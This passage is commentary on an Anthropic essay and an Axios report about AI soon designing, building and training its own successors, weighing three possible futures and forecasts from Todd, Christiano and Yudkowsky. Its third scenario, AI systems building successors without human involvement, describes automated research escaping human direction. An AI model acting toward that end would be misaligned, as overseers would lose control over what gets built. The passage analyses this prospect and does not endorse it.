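Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark (not the John Clark of the 1998 mailing list) as predicting that AI could take the critical step "in the near future" by designing, building and training more capable successors without human involvement. He and Favaro add that this isn't inevitable, and they give no date.

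Their essay describes three possible futures. In the first, progress levels off, perhaps because more compute and data can't produce research judgement. They consider this unlikely, because every ability they can measure has kept improving. In the second, which they think the evidence points to, AI does most of the work while people keep setting the direction. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends only on compute and how quickly the systems find more efficient methods.

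Favaro and Clark answer the objection that choosing the right problem matters most by arguing that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart. In between, they say, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is already good at that. They share Hanson's premise that progress comes from many small improvements but draw the opposite conclusion, because AI can make small improvements in bulk.

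The reply is convincing for the second future but less so for the third. If people still supply the rare large ideas, the supply of those ideas limits progress even when everything else is automated. Favaro and Clark suggest that good judgement may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires.

The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The calculation assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to hand over than the first. The results on judgement give some reason to doubt this.

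Christiano would expect the first AIs left in charge of building their successors to produce somewhat worse systems than people would have built with AI's help, and later attempts to gradually close the gap. Yudkowsky would expect the early attempts to stall within a generation or two, until one continues past that point.
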